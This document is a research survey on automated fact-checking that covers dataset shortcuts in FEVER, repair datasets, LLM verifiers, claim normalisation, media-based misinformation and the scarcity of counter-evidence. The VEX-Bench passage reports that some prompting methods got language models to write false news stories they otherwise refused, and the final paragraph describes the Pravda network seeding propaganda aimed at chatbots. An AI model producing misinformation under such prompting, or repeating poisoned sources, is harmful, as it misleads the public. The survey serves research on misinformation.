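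All three models were given evidence, and they lost between 23 and 28 points. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with give-away phrases, though. The new evidence is false, since Magic Johnson did play for the Lakers, and a model might rely on what it learned earlier instead. Schuster and colleagues would count that as a failure too, because facts change. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was correct until the tennis player won in July 2019, and a system that relies on what it learned earlier will get such claims wrong once they are out of date. Still, resisting false evidence is a different fault from reacting to "failed to", and the test set doesn't separate the two.

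If "did not" appears in 100 training claims and 83 of them are refuted, a model can learn to associate the phrase with that verdict. To counter this, Schuster and colleagues computed an extra weight for each claim so that no verdict dominated across all phrases. Each of the other 17 claims would have to count about nine times to bring the refuted share down to 35%, the share for "did not" after reweighting.

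After reweighting, the ten worst phrases were spread almost evenly over the three verdicts, but BERT regained only 3.3 of the 28 points it had lost, and its accuracy on FEVER fell by 1.6 points. ESIM regained 3.4 points and lost 4.8 on FEVER. The recovery should have been much larger if single phrases were the only problem. The models were probably also using subtler combinations of words, or relying on memory.

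Further training on symmetric pairs works better but lowers accuracy on FEVER more. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020), BERT's accuracy on a later release of the symmetric set rose from 74.8% to 87.1% after training on about 700 such examples, while its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. Part of the drop occurred because the new examples include no claims labelled "not enough information". Penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task made the drop smaller, with 85.1% accuracy on the symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER.

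Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, ask whether a model that gains on one test and loses on another has learned to reason better or has only become biased in a new direction. Their method keeps all the training claims at full weight but teaches the model to be less confident about the ones a biased model can guess. On three language tasks, including fact verification, they report gains on the harder tests without a loss on the original ones.

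The shortcut is still available to any model that learns from FEVER's claims. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a model trained on the dataset from scratch. The model reached about 84% accuracy when it could see the claim, but it tended to keep its verdict when the researchers swapped the evidence. When it had to rely on the evidence text alone, its accuracy stayed near 44%.

### What evidence adds, and where it adds nothing

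None of this means that models trained on FEVER ignore evidence. Thorne and Vlachos trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with and without the accompanying text on FEVER and on two datasets of real-world claims. MultiFC takes its claims from fact-checking websites and pairs them with search results. Liar-Plus adds text from the fact-checking articles to the PolitiFact statements in LIAR. Accuracy is in per cent:

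| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and accompanying text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.50 | 88.93 |
| FEVER, supported and refuted only | 79.09 | 92.24 |
| MultiFC | 46.02 | 44.83 |
| Liar-Plus | 28.74 | 20.48 |
| Liar-Plus, true or false only | 72.59 | 70.48 |

Giving a system the evidence raises its score on FEVER by 27 points. The gain falls to 13 points when claims labelled "not enough information" are left out. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because Thorne and Vlachos paired those claims with random sentences from a related page, as one version of the first baseline did, and a model can learn to spot such sentences. Still, 13 points is a real gain, and it is larger than the gain on either of the other two datasets.

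On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the claim-only model did better than the one that also saw the accompanying text. The model that scored 20.48% on Liar-Plus with all its verdicts may have failed to learn, since always answering with the most common verdict scores about the same on LIAR. The gap on MultiFC is only 1.2 points. The safe conclusion is that the text did not help, and Thorne and Vlachos do not regard it as real evidence in either dataset.

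Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, ran the opposite test by hiding the claim. Across several datasets, models most often did best when they saw only the evidence. A 2022 follow-up with the same main title attributes this to features of the search results that are typical of fake news, which models can use without seeing the claim.

These cues are harder to remove from datasets of real-world claims than from FEVER. In FEVER they come from annotators' habits, which better instructions can change. According to Thorne and Vlachos, the cues in LIAR and MultiFC reflect political viewpoints, which came with the claims. Removing them would turn real-world claims into synthetic ones. Some of these cues are useful, since certain kinds of statement are false more often than others. But a system that relies on them will fail on true statements that sound like rumours and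 on false ones in sober language, which a disinformation campaign can easily produce. Readers therefore need to see the claim-only score beside any score on real-world claims. If the two are close, the score is not evidence that the system can check claims.

### Three repairs

The organisers of FEVER first tried inviting people to break the systems. In their 2019 competition, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, some teams built systems, others wrote claims to defeat them, and a final round allowed for fixes. The organisers checked the new claims and computed each system's resilience:

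Resilience(*s*) = Σ *c*ₐ *f*(*s*, *a*) / Σ *c*ₐ

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the FEVER score of system *s* on the claims from attacking team *a*, and *c*ₐ is the share of that team's claims that were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules. Sloppy attacks thus count for less.

Every system scored much lower on the attackers' claims. The 2018 winner had a FEVER score of 64.21% but a resilience of 30.47%, and the best newcomer fell from 68.46% to 35.82%. Papelo, the 2018 team with the most precise evidence, had the second-lowest FEVER score of the eight systems but the highest resilience, 37.31%. The attackers had to submit equal numbers of claims for each verdict, so answering "not enough information" every time should score about 33%, and five of the eight systems scored below that.

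Only some of the attacks targeted wording cues. One team changed "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", and others wrote claims that need several steps of reasoning or that share few words with the evidence. On nine claims of this last kind, no system returned the right evidence with the right verdict, but the verdicts alone were right 43% of the time on average. The only team to submit a fix added rules for dates and a better search for linked pages, which raised its system's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%. FEVER 2.0 showed that the systems were brittle but gave their builders only a small set of examples to learn from.

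Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) tried to fix the training data. For *Get Your Vitamin C!*, they collected more than 100,000 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, and annotators wrote claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other refutes. For example, an article on spaying once said that spayed animals tend to gain weight, and an editor later changed it to call this a superstition. The claim "Spayed animals gain weight" is paired with both versions, so a system can't label both pairs correctly from the claim alone. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, has over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs, including some made by altering FEVER's evidence.

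The VitaminC paper tested whether FEVER-trained models changed their verdict when given contrary evidence. A small model did so in only 56% of cases, but in 86% after training on VitaminC as well. A larger model went from 65% to 91%. Its accuracy on the symmetric set rose from 87.1% to 94.8%, and on FEVER it lost less than half a point. This is a much better trade-off than reweighting offers, probably because the examples teach models to compare the claim with the evidence, while reweighting only suppresses a cue. *R2VC* (2026) still trains its verdict model on VitaminC and tests it on FEVER. VitaminC's coverage is limited because real edits mostly concern facts that change often, such as sales figures and case counts.

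Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) tried to keep these cues out of FEVEROUS, the successor to FEVER that adds tables and lists. Because people left to themselves tend to write true claims, the team told annotators whether the first claim they wrote from each passage should be true or false, in equal numbers. They also measured the association between words and verdicts during annotation and found no strong link. A BERT model given only the claim got 58% of verdicts right, against 56% for always answering "supported". The corresponding figures for FEVER are 62% and 33%.

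In FEVEROUS, the wording of some claims still hints at the verdict. Claims that annotators made by altering an earlier claim are more often refuted, which Aly and colleagues attribute to negation and swapped names. Even so, FEVEROUS is the strongest evidence that careful construction can remove most of the problem, though only for claims that annotators write to order. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset leaves out cherry-picking, in which people mislead with facts that are true in isolation, and balancing words against verdicts cannot fix that omission.

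### Models that never trained on FEVER

A claim-only model has to learn from labelled examples that "did not" usually means "refuted". A large language model that answers from a prompt has not been trained on those examples, unless FEVER's public files were in its training text, so one might expect it to avoid this problem.

Some evidence suggests that prompted models have different troubles with wording. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) finds that current models often repeat the same answer when researchers insert "not" or "never" into a question. If this carries over to fact-checking, a prompted model would sometimes treat "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" like its opposite, which is the reverse of the mistake that models learn from FEVER. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six kinds of shortcut in language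 tasks. Larger models were more likely to use these shortcuts when prompted directly or with a few examples, and less so when asked to reason step by step. Giving a model a few FEVER claims as examples may therefore reintroduce some of the dataset's cues.

Large language models can also draw on facts remembered from training. *ContextClaim* reports that GPT-4o scored 88.70% on supported and refuted FEVER claims without evidence. RoBERTa reached 79.09% after training on the claims, although the two test sets are not identical. GPT-4o's advantage probably comes mostly from remembered facts, but the experiment doesn't separate these from cues in the claims' wording. Nobody has run the equivalent of the random-vector test on GPT-4o, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since its knowledge can't be removed. Models have fewer remembered facts to draw on for newer claims. In *(Fact) Check Your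 Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked the language model Llama 3.1 for verdicts without evidence, and it answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of the claims.

A high claim-only score used to point to a flaw in how the annotators had written the claims, but now it may only mean that the claims are about famous people. The precision and recall figures in *ContextClaim* imply that GPT-4o's small gain from seeing a summary of relevant Wikipedia pages combines two opposite changes. With the summary, the model correctly identified about 91% of the supported claims, up from 86%, but only about 88% of the refuted ones, down from 92%.

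## How circulating false claims differ from test claims

In all the tests described so far, researchers give the system a finished claim. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) includes an example from FEVER, "Telemundo is an English-language television network". This claim makes one statement about one company and means the same to every reader. Even when a FEVER claim contains an ambiguous name, the rest of the claim tends to make the meaning clear. One claim about "Poseidon" has box-office takings and a budget in it, so it must refer to the film and not the Greek god.

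Posts on social media are rarely this tidy. One that Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov (2023) reprint in *From Chaos to Clarity* begins "Did you know when ur child turns 6". It tells parents that they can add the child "as authorized user to one of ur credit cards", that they should never hand over the card, and that twelve years of payments will give the child an "unbelievable credit score". Before a FEVER-style system could start on this post, someone would have to:

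- find the claims among the advice ("never give them the card" is neither true nor false);
- decide whether any of them is worth checking;
- supply what the post leaves out, such as the country, the date and the bank, since card issuers set different rules;
- separate the claims, because it could be true that a six-year-old can be an authorized user and false that this leads to an excellent credit score.

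FEVER's annotators did all of this in advance by writing one fact at a time about a known Wikipedia page.

### Turning a post into a claim

Claim detection is the task of picking out statements worth checking. CheckThat!, a yearly series of shared tasks, puts it at the start of its pipeline. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, report that experts have repeatedly named this step as particularly important to them. The next step is to search for earlier fact-checks, because people keep rewording and recirculating claims that fact-checkers have already shown to be false.

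Claim normalisation is the rewriting of a messy post as one short statement that a fact-checker could verify. To study it, Sundriyal and colleagues collected 6,388 English posts along with the claims that fact-checkers had written for them. The posts are on average nearly three times as long as the claims. But fact-checkers do more than shorten, as three of the pairs show:

| What the post said | The fact-checkers' claim | What changed |
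|---|---|---|
| Aluminium from foil can get into food, and raised levels in the body "have been linked to" osteoporosis and Alzheimer's | "Cooking in Aluminum foil causes Alzheimer's Disease" | A link became a cause |
| Parents can add a six-year-old to "one of ur credit cards" | "6-year-old kids can be added as authorized users on all credit cards" | One card became all cards |
| "#Hope4Cancer says #RootCanal causes #CANCER", then "Monsters" and "#FalseHope4Cancer" | "Root canal treatment causes cancer" | The writer seems to be attacking the claim, and the attack disappeared |

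The claims about foil and credit cards are easier to refute than the posts behind them. The fact-checkers may have had good reason to word the claims more bluntly, since they were probably answering many versions of the same rumour, some blunter than these posts. But most datasets of real-world claims take their wording from fact-checkers, so systems are tested on the blunt version rather than the hedged one that people read.

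The scoring has the same problem. Sundriyal and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-3 to look for claims that are verifiable, likely to be false, of public interest and potentially harmful, and then to rewrite them. This raised the scores for similarity in meaning to the fact-checkers' claims by about two to three points over ordinary prompts. The 2025 CheckThat! lab made normalisation a task in many languages. *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) explains that the lab scored it with METEOR, a measure from machine translation that matches words, word stems and synonyms against a reference text. If a system wrote that foil "is linked to" Alzheimer's rather than "causes" it, the claim would be truer to the post but would match the reference less well.

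Supplying a claim's missing context is often harder than rewording it. Struß and colleagues give the example "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", which identifies neither the study nor the vaccine. In one of the 2026 tasks, systems get posts like this in English, German and French and have to find the paper each one refers to. They search a collection of 10,000 papers, described in *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). A system scores 1 point for ranking the right paper first, 1/2 for second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and nothing if the paper is ranked lower. The best average on the leaderboard in *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) is 0.763, equivalent to ranking the right paper first for about 76% of posts and missing it for the rest. That is a good result, but a fact-checker has to search far more than 10,000 papers, and many posts refer to no paper at all.

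Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce a framework called FactArena in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. They had 16 language models, mostly from 2025, split complex claims into parts, find evidence for them and give a verdict. Four of the models also judged the answers in pairs, and Lin and colleagues converted the wins and losses into chess-style ratings. The models differed less at splitting claims than at finding evidence. By these ratings, the best model would beat the worst about 84% of the time at splitting claims and 95% of the time at finding evidence.

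Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correct verdicts, at 66.5%, but came fourth when the judges considered the whole process. These rankings are somewhat uncertain, since the judges' joint decision matched that of human experts in only 75% of the comparisons that both made. A bigger limitation is that the 400 claims came from FEVEROUS and a similar dataset, HOVER, both built from Wikipedia. FactArena's "claim extraction" therefore means dividing a clearly written sentence into smaller ones, and doesn't test whether a model can find the claim in a post about credit cards.

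### Pictures, video and captions

Sundriyal and colleagues left out many posts because they consisted only of an image or a video, which excludes a lot of what fact-checkers deal with. For *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had 83 trained raters review 135,838 English-language fact-checks, most of them published between 2016 and 2023. About 80% of the recent claims relied on an image, a video or a recording. Videos overtook images in 2022 and now appear in more than 60% of the claims that involve media, so roughly half of the recent claims involve video.

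The 80% figure is broad because it includes any claim that would be much less effective without its picture, even if the claim would still make sense as text. Glockner and colleagues looked at 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside only 25 because checking them meant examining images or identifying scam pages and impostor messages. They could at least put the other claims into words.

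Putting an image-based claim into words can change what needs checking. One picture in *AMMeBa* was said to show the Tower One Hotel in Nakuru, Kenya, but it actually shows the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore. A text-only system might be given a sentence about a hotel in Nakuru and check whether the hotel exists, when the false claim is about what the photograph shows. Software that looks for altered pixels wouldn't help either, because the photo is genuine. Dufour and colleagues found that this kind of deception, a real image with a false account of what it shows, was the most common in every period for which they had enough data.

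Their data ended in November 2023, before AI-generated images and video became as good as they are now. A later study suggests that false captions are still in the lead. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 posts on X, from 2021 to January 2026, to which users had attached Community Notes (short corrections that other users rate):

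| Type of misleading media | Images (%) | Videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with a misleading caption or context | 60.2 | 75.6 |
| Edited | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| AI-generated | 16.3 | 12.8 |

A language model and a list of keywords assigned these labels, which matched a hand-checked sample 87% to 95% of the time. Because X's users chose the posts, the result doesn't depend on the preferences of professional fact-checkers. But it can't be used to estimate how much misinformation involves media, since Chrysidis and colleagues looked only for notes that mentioned images or videos.

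The share of AI-generated media is growing, and posts containing it spread further than others. AI-generated images were, on average, 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of posts as among all posts with images. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), claims with confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of all checks by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Part of that rise may reflect what fact-checkers were looking for. Only 33 of the 112 articles in the study stated outright that AI was involved.

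### Accurate statements that mislead

A post can also mislead without a false statement or a false picture. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant, whether or not its individual statements are true. Common ways to create this gap are leaving out information, attributing a quotation to the wrong person and inviting a conclusion that the facts don't support. One post in the CheckThat! paper-finding task reports that a single dose of the drug ivermectin stopped the coronavirus growing in cell culture. A reader could easily conclude that ivermectin cures COVID-19, which an experiment on cells can't show.

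The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a study of Facebook by Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. It covers 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that were popular on the platform in the first three months of 2021. They estimated the effect of the links in three steps:

1. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how this changed their intention to get vaccinated.
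2. They used ratings from other participants and machine learning to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 links.
3. They combined each predicted effect with the number of people on Facebook who saw the link.

Headlines suggesting the vaccine was harmful to health discouraged people most. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, adds that this held whether or not the headline was true.

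Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine, but they got only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion total. Spread over Facebook's US users, the flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per person. The unflagged links lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The most viewed of these was a Chicago Tribune story whose headline said that "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), it got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

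The factor of 46 is based on predictions of what people intend to do, not records of who got vaccinated. Fact-checking itself may also account for some of the gap, since Facebook showed flagged content to fewer people. VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* notes that the study covered only links and left out videos, photos and text posts. Much fact-checked misinformation involves images and video, so outright falsehoods may have done more harm than these figures suggest. But the gap would have to shrink enormously before flagged falsehoods mattered more than misleading news stories.

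The Tribune headline is a hard case for a FEVER-style system. The doctor did die two weeks after the vaccination, so "supported" is the correct verdict and would be scored as correct. Splitting the headline into smaller claims wouldn't help, because each of them is also true. Some newer datasets try to cover such cases. AVeriTeC has a verdict that includes cherry-picking, and *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a claim leaves out crucial context separately from whether it is true.

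### What fact-checkers choose to check

Nearly every dataset of real-world claims starts from published fact-checks, and fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. Full Fact looks for claims that bear on a current public debate, could harm people, are spreading widely, would make a good example of a deceptive tactic, or have been reported by Facebook and Instagram users. It also drops some investigations that are inconclusive or find no misinformation. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this makes false claims and clear-cut cases overrepresented in published checks, and they warn against using the checks to draw general conclusions about what circulates.

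The claims that PolitiFact checks lean strongly towards false. Glockner and colleagues collected 20,274 claims that it checked between 2007 and 2021. The share of false claims grew after 2016, and by 2021 fewer than 10% of the claims were rated "true" or "mostly true". These figures don't measure how often American politicians said untrue things, because PolitiFact may have spent more of its time on obviously false rumours.

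Rothermel and colleagues found an even more lopsided mix when they built VeriTaS, which has 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages. Only about 0.3% of the published fact-checks yielded a claim that was true, had enough context and came with correctly described media. This standard is stricter than PolitiFact's "mostly true", so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

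On claims chosen like this, a program that rejects everything would be right more than nine times in ten, but on a live feed, where most statements are probably accurate, it would raise mostly false alarms. Claim detection can have the same bias. One of the criteria that Sundriyal and colleagues gave GPT-3 was that a claim should be likely to be false, so a system that follows their prompt will miss ordinary true statements, which a fact-checking system also has to recognise.

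To balance their benchmark, VeriTaS, Rothermel and colleagues had language models write corrected versions of about 32,000 false or misleading claims. They then removed the 23% that nobody would plausibly share, since a system could otherwise learn to recognize true claims by how dull they are. This is a sensible fix, and the two groups shouldn't differ much in style because the models had also reworded the false claims. However, nearly all the true claims in VeriTaS are synthetic. FEVER's annotators worked in the opposite direction, starting from true sentences and making some of them false.

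The wording of circulating false claims is hard to recover. Fact-checkers publish a summary of each claim in a standard machine-readable format, but Rothermel and colleagues found that these summaries often revealed the verdict, broke off mid-sentence or ignored the picture that the claim was about. Only 13.3% of the summaries linked to the original post. The team searched the fact-checking articles for further links, but still discarded more than half of the fact-checks at this step because they couldn't retrieve the original.

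Fact-checkers don't always pick claims that matter. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of their 112 AI-related cases had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 of them because too few people believed the claim. High accuracy on fact-checked claims is therefore weak evidence that a system would reduce harm, since many harmless claims count as much toward the score as dangerous ones.

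### False claims written by language models

A language model can write a false news story for about a cent. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how much work such stories create for the people who have to check them. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and seven ways of prompting them for misinformation. They asked each model, with each prompting method, for two articles on each of 60 topics, one invented and one distorting a true article, which made 5,880 attempts. The models refused about two thirds of plain requests for an invented story, but almost no requests that used the most effective prompting method.

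Another model, GPT-5.2, rated each article from 1 to 5 on how many checkable statements it contained, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism and how much effort it would take to check. On a sample of 100 articles, its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of two people. The ratings describe how an article looks to someone deciding what to check, before they look anything up.

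Huang and colleagues then had a fact-checking agent, a language model with web search, check the articles:

| | Invented stories | Distorted true articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims for which the agent found support, by prompting method | 10–53% | 25–83% |
| Rated effort to check, out of 100, by prompting method | 48–79 | 39–68 |

With six of the seven prompting methods, more than half of the claims in the distorted articles had support, compared with about 96% in the true originals. Most of a distorted article's claims can therefore pass a claim-by-claim check while the article still leaves a false impression, as the Tribune headline did without any false statement.

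Checking an article cost 17.9 cents on average and writing it cost 1.45 cents, a ratio of 12.4. For the cheapest model, the ratio was 169. These ratios mostly reflect how cheap writing has become. The agent would probably spend about as much to check a false story written by a person, since it would have to look up the same kinds of statements.

It remains open whether false claims written by language models are harder to verify than those written by people. Huang and colleagues compared models and prompting methods with one another but had no human-written falsehoods. Their articles are also synthetic, in that nobody posted or believed them. A better sample is hard to collect from what circulates, because fact-checkers mostly recognise AI content by visible or audible glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, and text has none.

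The experiment does show why some of these stories are difficult to check. The models tended to combine real institutions, such as the Federal Reserve, with invented experts. The higher an article's rated effort, the more of its claims the agent could neither support nor refute. Settling some of these claims would have required an expert or non-public information.

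## Why many false claims have no contradicting evidence to find

A checker often can't find evidence that supports or refutes a false claim someone has made up. Huang and colleagues' agent had this problem with many statements in machine-written false stories. This is not a problem for FEVER's false claims, because annotators made them by altering facts that Wikipedia records. To refute "Telemundo is an English-language television network", a system only has to find that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish.

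PolitiFact once checked a claim that drug companies could kill half a million sharks to produce COVID-19 vaccines. Glockner and colleagues use this as the central example in their 2022 paper. If the claim were true, reporters would probably have covered it. Because it was false, no one had written that vaccine makers would not kill the sharks. The fact-checkers instead refuted the claim by finding the false assumption behind it, that COVID-19 vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

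Then PolitiFact published its article, so the web now contains a refutation. A system that gets the shark claim right today may simply have found that article, which didn't exist when the claim was new.

### The source guarantee

Counter-evidence makes a claim impossible whatever the claimant's reasons were, as official statistics can. Where none exists, a checker has to go after the reasons, and for that the checker needs what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee. This is an assurance that the evidence either is the claimant's reason for the claim or refers to it. Four of their examples show what it does:

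| False claim | What lay behind it | Why it fails once the source is known |
|---|---|---|
| Having to fill out a ballot with a Sharpie pen is voter fraud | A belief that Sharpies invalidate ballots | The belief is wrong |
| The Biden administration will start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 | Tax legislation | The legislation doesn't support the claim |
| The Barcelona terrorist is Barack Obama's cousin | A satirical article | Somebody made it up as a joke |
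| People in Holland are protesting against COVID-19 measures | A real protest | The protest was against gas extraction |

None of these sources, by itself, contradicts the claim based on it. A tax law that never mentions spying doesn't rule spying out, and people can protest against gas extraction one week and COVID-19 measures the next. With the guarantee, the checker no longer needs a contradiction and only has to show that the claim doesn't follow from its source or that the source is worthless.

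A source guarantee in turn depends on knowing the context in which the claim first appeared. Fact-checkers normally have this context because they start from a post or a speech and can trace it back across platforms, but a FEVER-style system is given only a sentence.

Glockner and colleagues argue that a system working from the sentence alone gets caught in a circle. Suppose it is checking the claim about Holland and finds a report on the gas protest:

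1. The report refutes the claim only if both describe the same protest.
2. Judged by their content, they describe different protests, so the system can match them only if it knows that the claim gives a false account of the one in the report.
3. A system that knows this already knows that the claim is false.

The remaining options are to find counter-evidence or to get the source guarantee from something other than the content, such as the post's context.

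The circularity seems less of a problem in practice than in theory, because a checker can guess that the two protests are the same and then test the guess, for example by comparing dates, places and photographs. But these tests also need context, so a dataset that strips claims of their context still removes the means of refuting many of them.

### How fact-checkers refuted 100 claims

To find out how common such claims are, Glockner and colleagues drew 50 false claims at random from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes. Half came from MultiFC, whose claims date from before 2019, and half from 2020 and 2021. They read each fact-checking article to see how the fact-checkers had refuted the claim. Leaving aside the 25 that turned on images or scams, there were 75:

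| What the fact-checkers relied on | Needs the source guarantee | MultiFC | 2020–21 | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence | No | 10 | 10 | 20 | 26.7% |
| Evidence against the claimant's reasoning | Yes | 19 | 16 | 35 | 46.7% |
| A source that isn't credible, such as satire | Yes | 9 | 5 | 14 | 18.7% |
| The lack of any trusted evidence for the claim | No | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6.7% |
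| Expert statements alone | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.3% |

Fact-checkers needed the source guarantee for 49 of the 75 claims, or about two thirds. They had counter-evidence for 20. (The paper gives this share as 20% in one place and 26% in another, because the lower figure also counts the 25 claims set aside.)

The sample is small, so if it is a random sample of claims from the two sites, the true share that fact-checkers refute with counter-evidence could be from about 18% to 38%. Both sites publish in English and mostly check claims from countries with plentiful official records, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Sorting the claims also takes judgement, since fact-checkers often use several strategies at once. In a pilot, though, two of the researchers agreed on nine of ten claims.

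The table also records only how fact-checkers did refute each claim. They may have traced a claim's source because that was quicker or made a better article, even when counter-evidence existed. Saying that two thirds of false claims cannot be refuted without the source is therefore somewhat stronger than the data allow. This probably doesn't affect the overall finding much, though, since nobody publishes a statement that a terrorist is unrelated to Obama until someone alleges that he is related.

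The wording of a claim doesn't show whether contradicting evidence exists. "90% of rural women and 55% of all women are illiterate in Morocco" looks like a claim that official statistics could settle, but no comparable statistics existed. Fact-checkers refuted it by showing that it relied on a ten-year-old report. In contrast, there was evidence contradicting the claim that Obama's policies had caused rolling blackouts, because the blackouts had natural causes.

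Counter-evidence can also take a lot of work to assemble. An interview transcript is enough to refute the claim that Ron DeSantis was never asked about the coronavirus. But to check Donald Trump's claim that illegal immigration wasn't on anybody's mind until he raised it, a fact-checker has to find the date of his announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after it.

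### When silence counts as evidence

Under FEVER's rules, the shark claim would probably get "not enough information", since nothing contradicts it. Many current systems follow the same convention. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedic text written by a language model, lets its checking model answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. Without this rule, a model might mark a claim as false just because the evidence doesn't mention it.

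The rule is sensible for an encyclopedia, but it limits what a system can do about misinformation. A system that could refute only the claims for which fact-checkers had counter-evidence would refute 20 of the 75 and at best answer "not enough information" for the rest. That answer would not help a moderator decide what to do about the shark story.

People do draw conclusions from silence, as the fact-checkers did with five of the claims. Whether they should depends on how likely it is that someone would have reported the event. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before anyone searches, and *r* the probability that a search would find a credible report of it if it were true. Assume that a false claim never gets a credible report. If the search then finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true becomes

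*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5 of being true, and let *r* be the probability that a search would find supporting evidence if it were true. For a claim that drug companies carried out a mass killing of sharks, *r* might be 0.95, and finding no evidence lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 5%. For a rumour about a small-town official, *r* might be 0.2, and the probability falls only to 44%. A system that treated both cases alike would either miss the false shark story or call many true local stories false. FEVER can't show whether a system can distinguish these cases, because its "not enough information" label describes what Wikipedia contains, and a claim's absence from Wikipedia is little evidence that it is false.

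### Sixteen datasets

If so many false claims lack counter-evidence, where did datasets of false claims get their refuting evidence? Glockner and colleagues examined 16 such datasets, all with claims derived from natural sources (which excludes FEVER). They asked whether the evidence in each would justify the verdict to a human reader, and whether a checker could have had it before anyone had fact-checked the claim.

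| Where the false claims or the evidence came from | Datasets | Evidence is sufficient | Evidence is unleaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers or players wrote or reworded the false claims | 6 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Real claims, with the fact-checking article as evidence | 2 | Yes | No |
| Real claims, with evidence that annotators judged | 2 | No | Yes |
| Real claims, with the documents that fact-checkers used | 3 | No | Yes |
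| Real claims, with search results | 3 | No | No |

None of the ten datasets with real-world false claims passes both tests. The fourth group's failure is the most informative, because its evidence comes from the fact-checkers' own documents, which should be ideal. Annotators recorded how each snippet bears on the claim in only one dataset of that group. Most of its claims are false, yet most of the snippets that either support or refute a claim support it. In 45.5% of cases, the annotators found that the snippet did neither. This is probably because fact-checking articles link to the claim's origin, which naturally agrees with it, and to documents about the claimant's reasoning, which may never mention the claim. A page about squalene, for example, is useful only to someone who knows the story behind the shark claim, so a model that just compares the two texts can't use it.

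Some datasets record a claimant's own source because they draw on places where people have to give one, such as a strictly moderated forum, scientific papers or Wikipedia. However, they do so only for true claims, and their false claims are artificial.

Glockner and colleagues consider the datasets highly important and useful despite these flaws. They object to using them as evidence that a system could refute new misinformation. For other tasks, such as recognising that a post repeats a claim someone has already checked, a system should search existing fact-checks.

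### What a search returns instead

A search of the real web for a false claim often finds pages that agree with it, whereas in the formula above the search finds nothing. Glockner and colleagues manually checked the search snippets attached to 100 false claims in MultiFC for which an automatic filter had found no leaked evidence. The filter had missed leaked evidence for 32 of them. Of the other 68 claims, only five had a snippet that refuted even part of the claim.

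Supporting snippets were much easier to find, turning up for 40 of the 100 claims. For 35 of those, the snippets were themselves misinformation, and the other five claims had later come true. A system that took its search results at face value would thus be more likely to find support for one of these claims than an honest refutation. In a dataset of Arabic claims that Glockner and colleagues surveyed, more documents also agreed with the false claims than disagreed.

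A data void is a topic on which little reliable material exists. Pages may fill a void by accident, but some people create them for that purpose. About 150 websites known as the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

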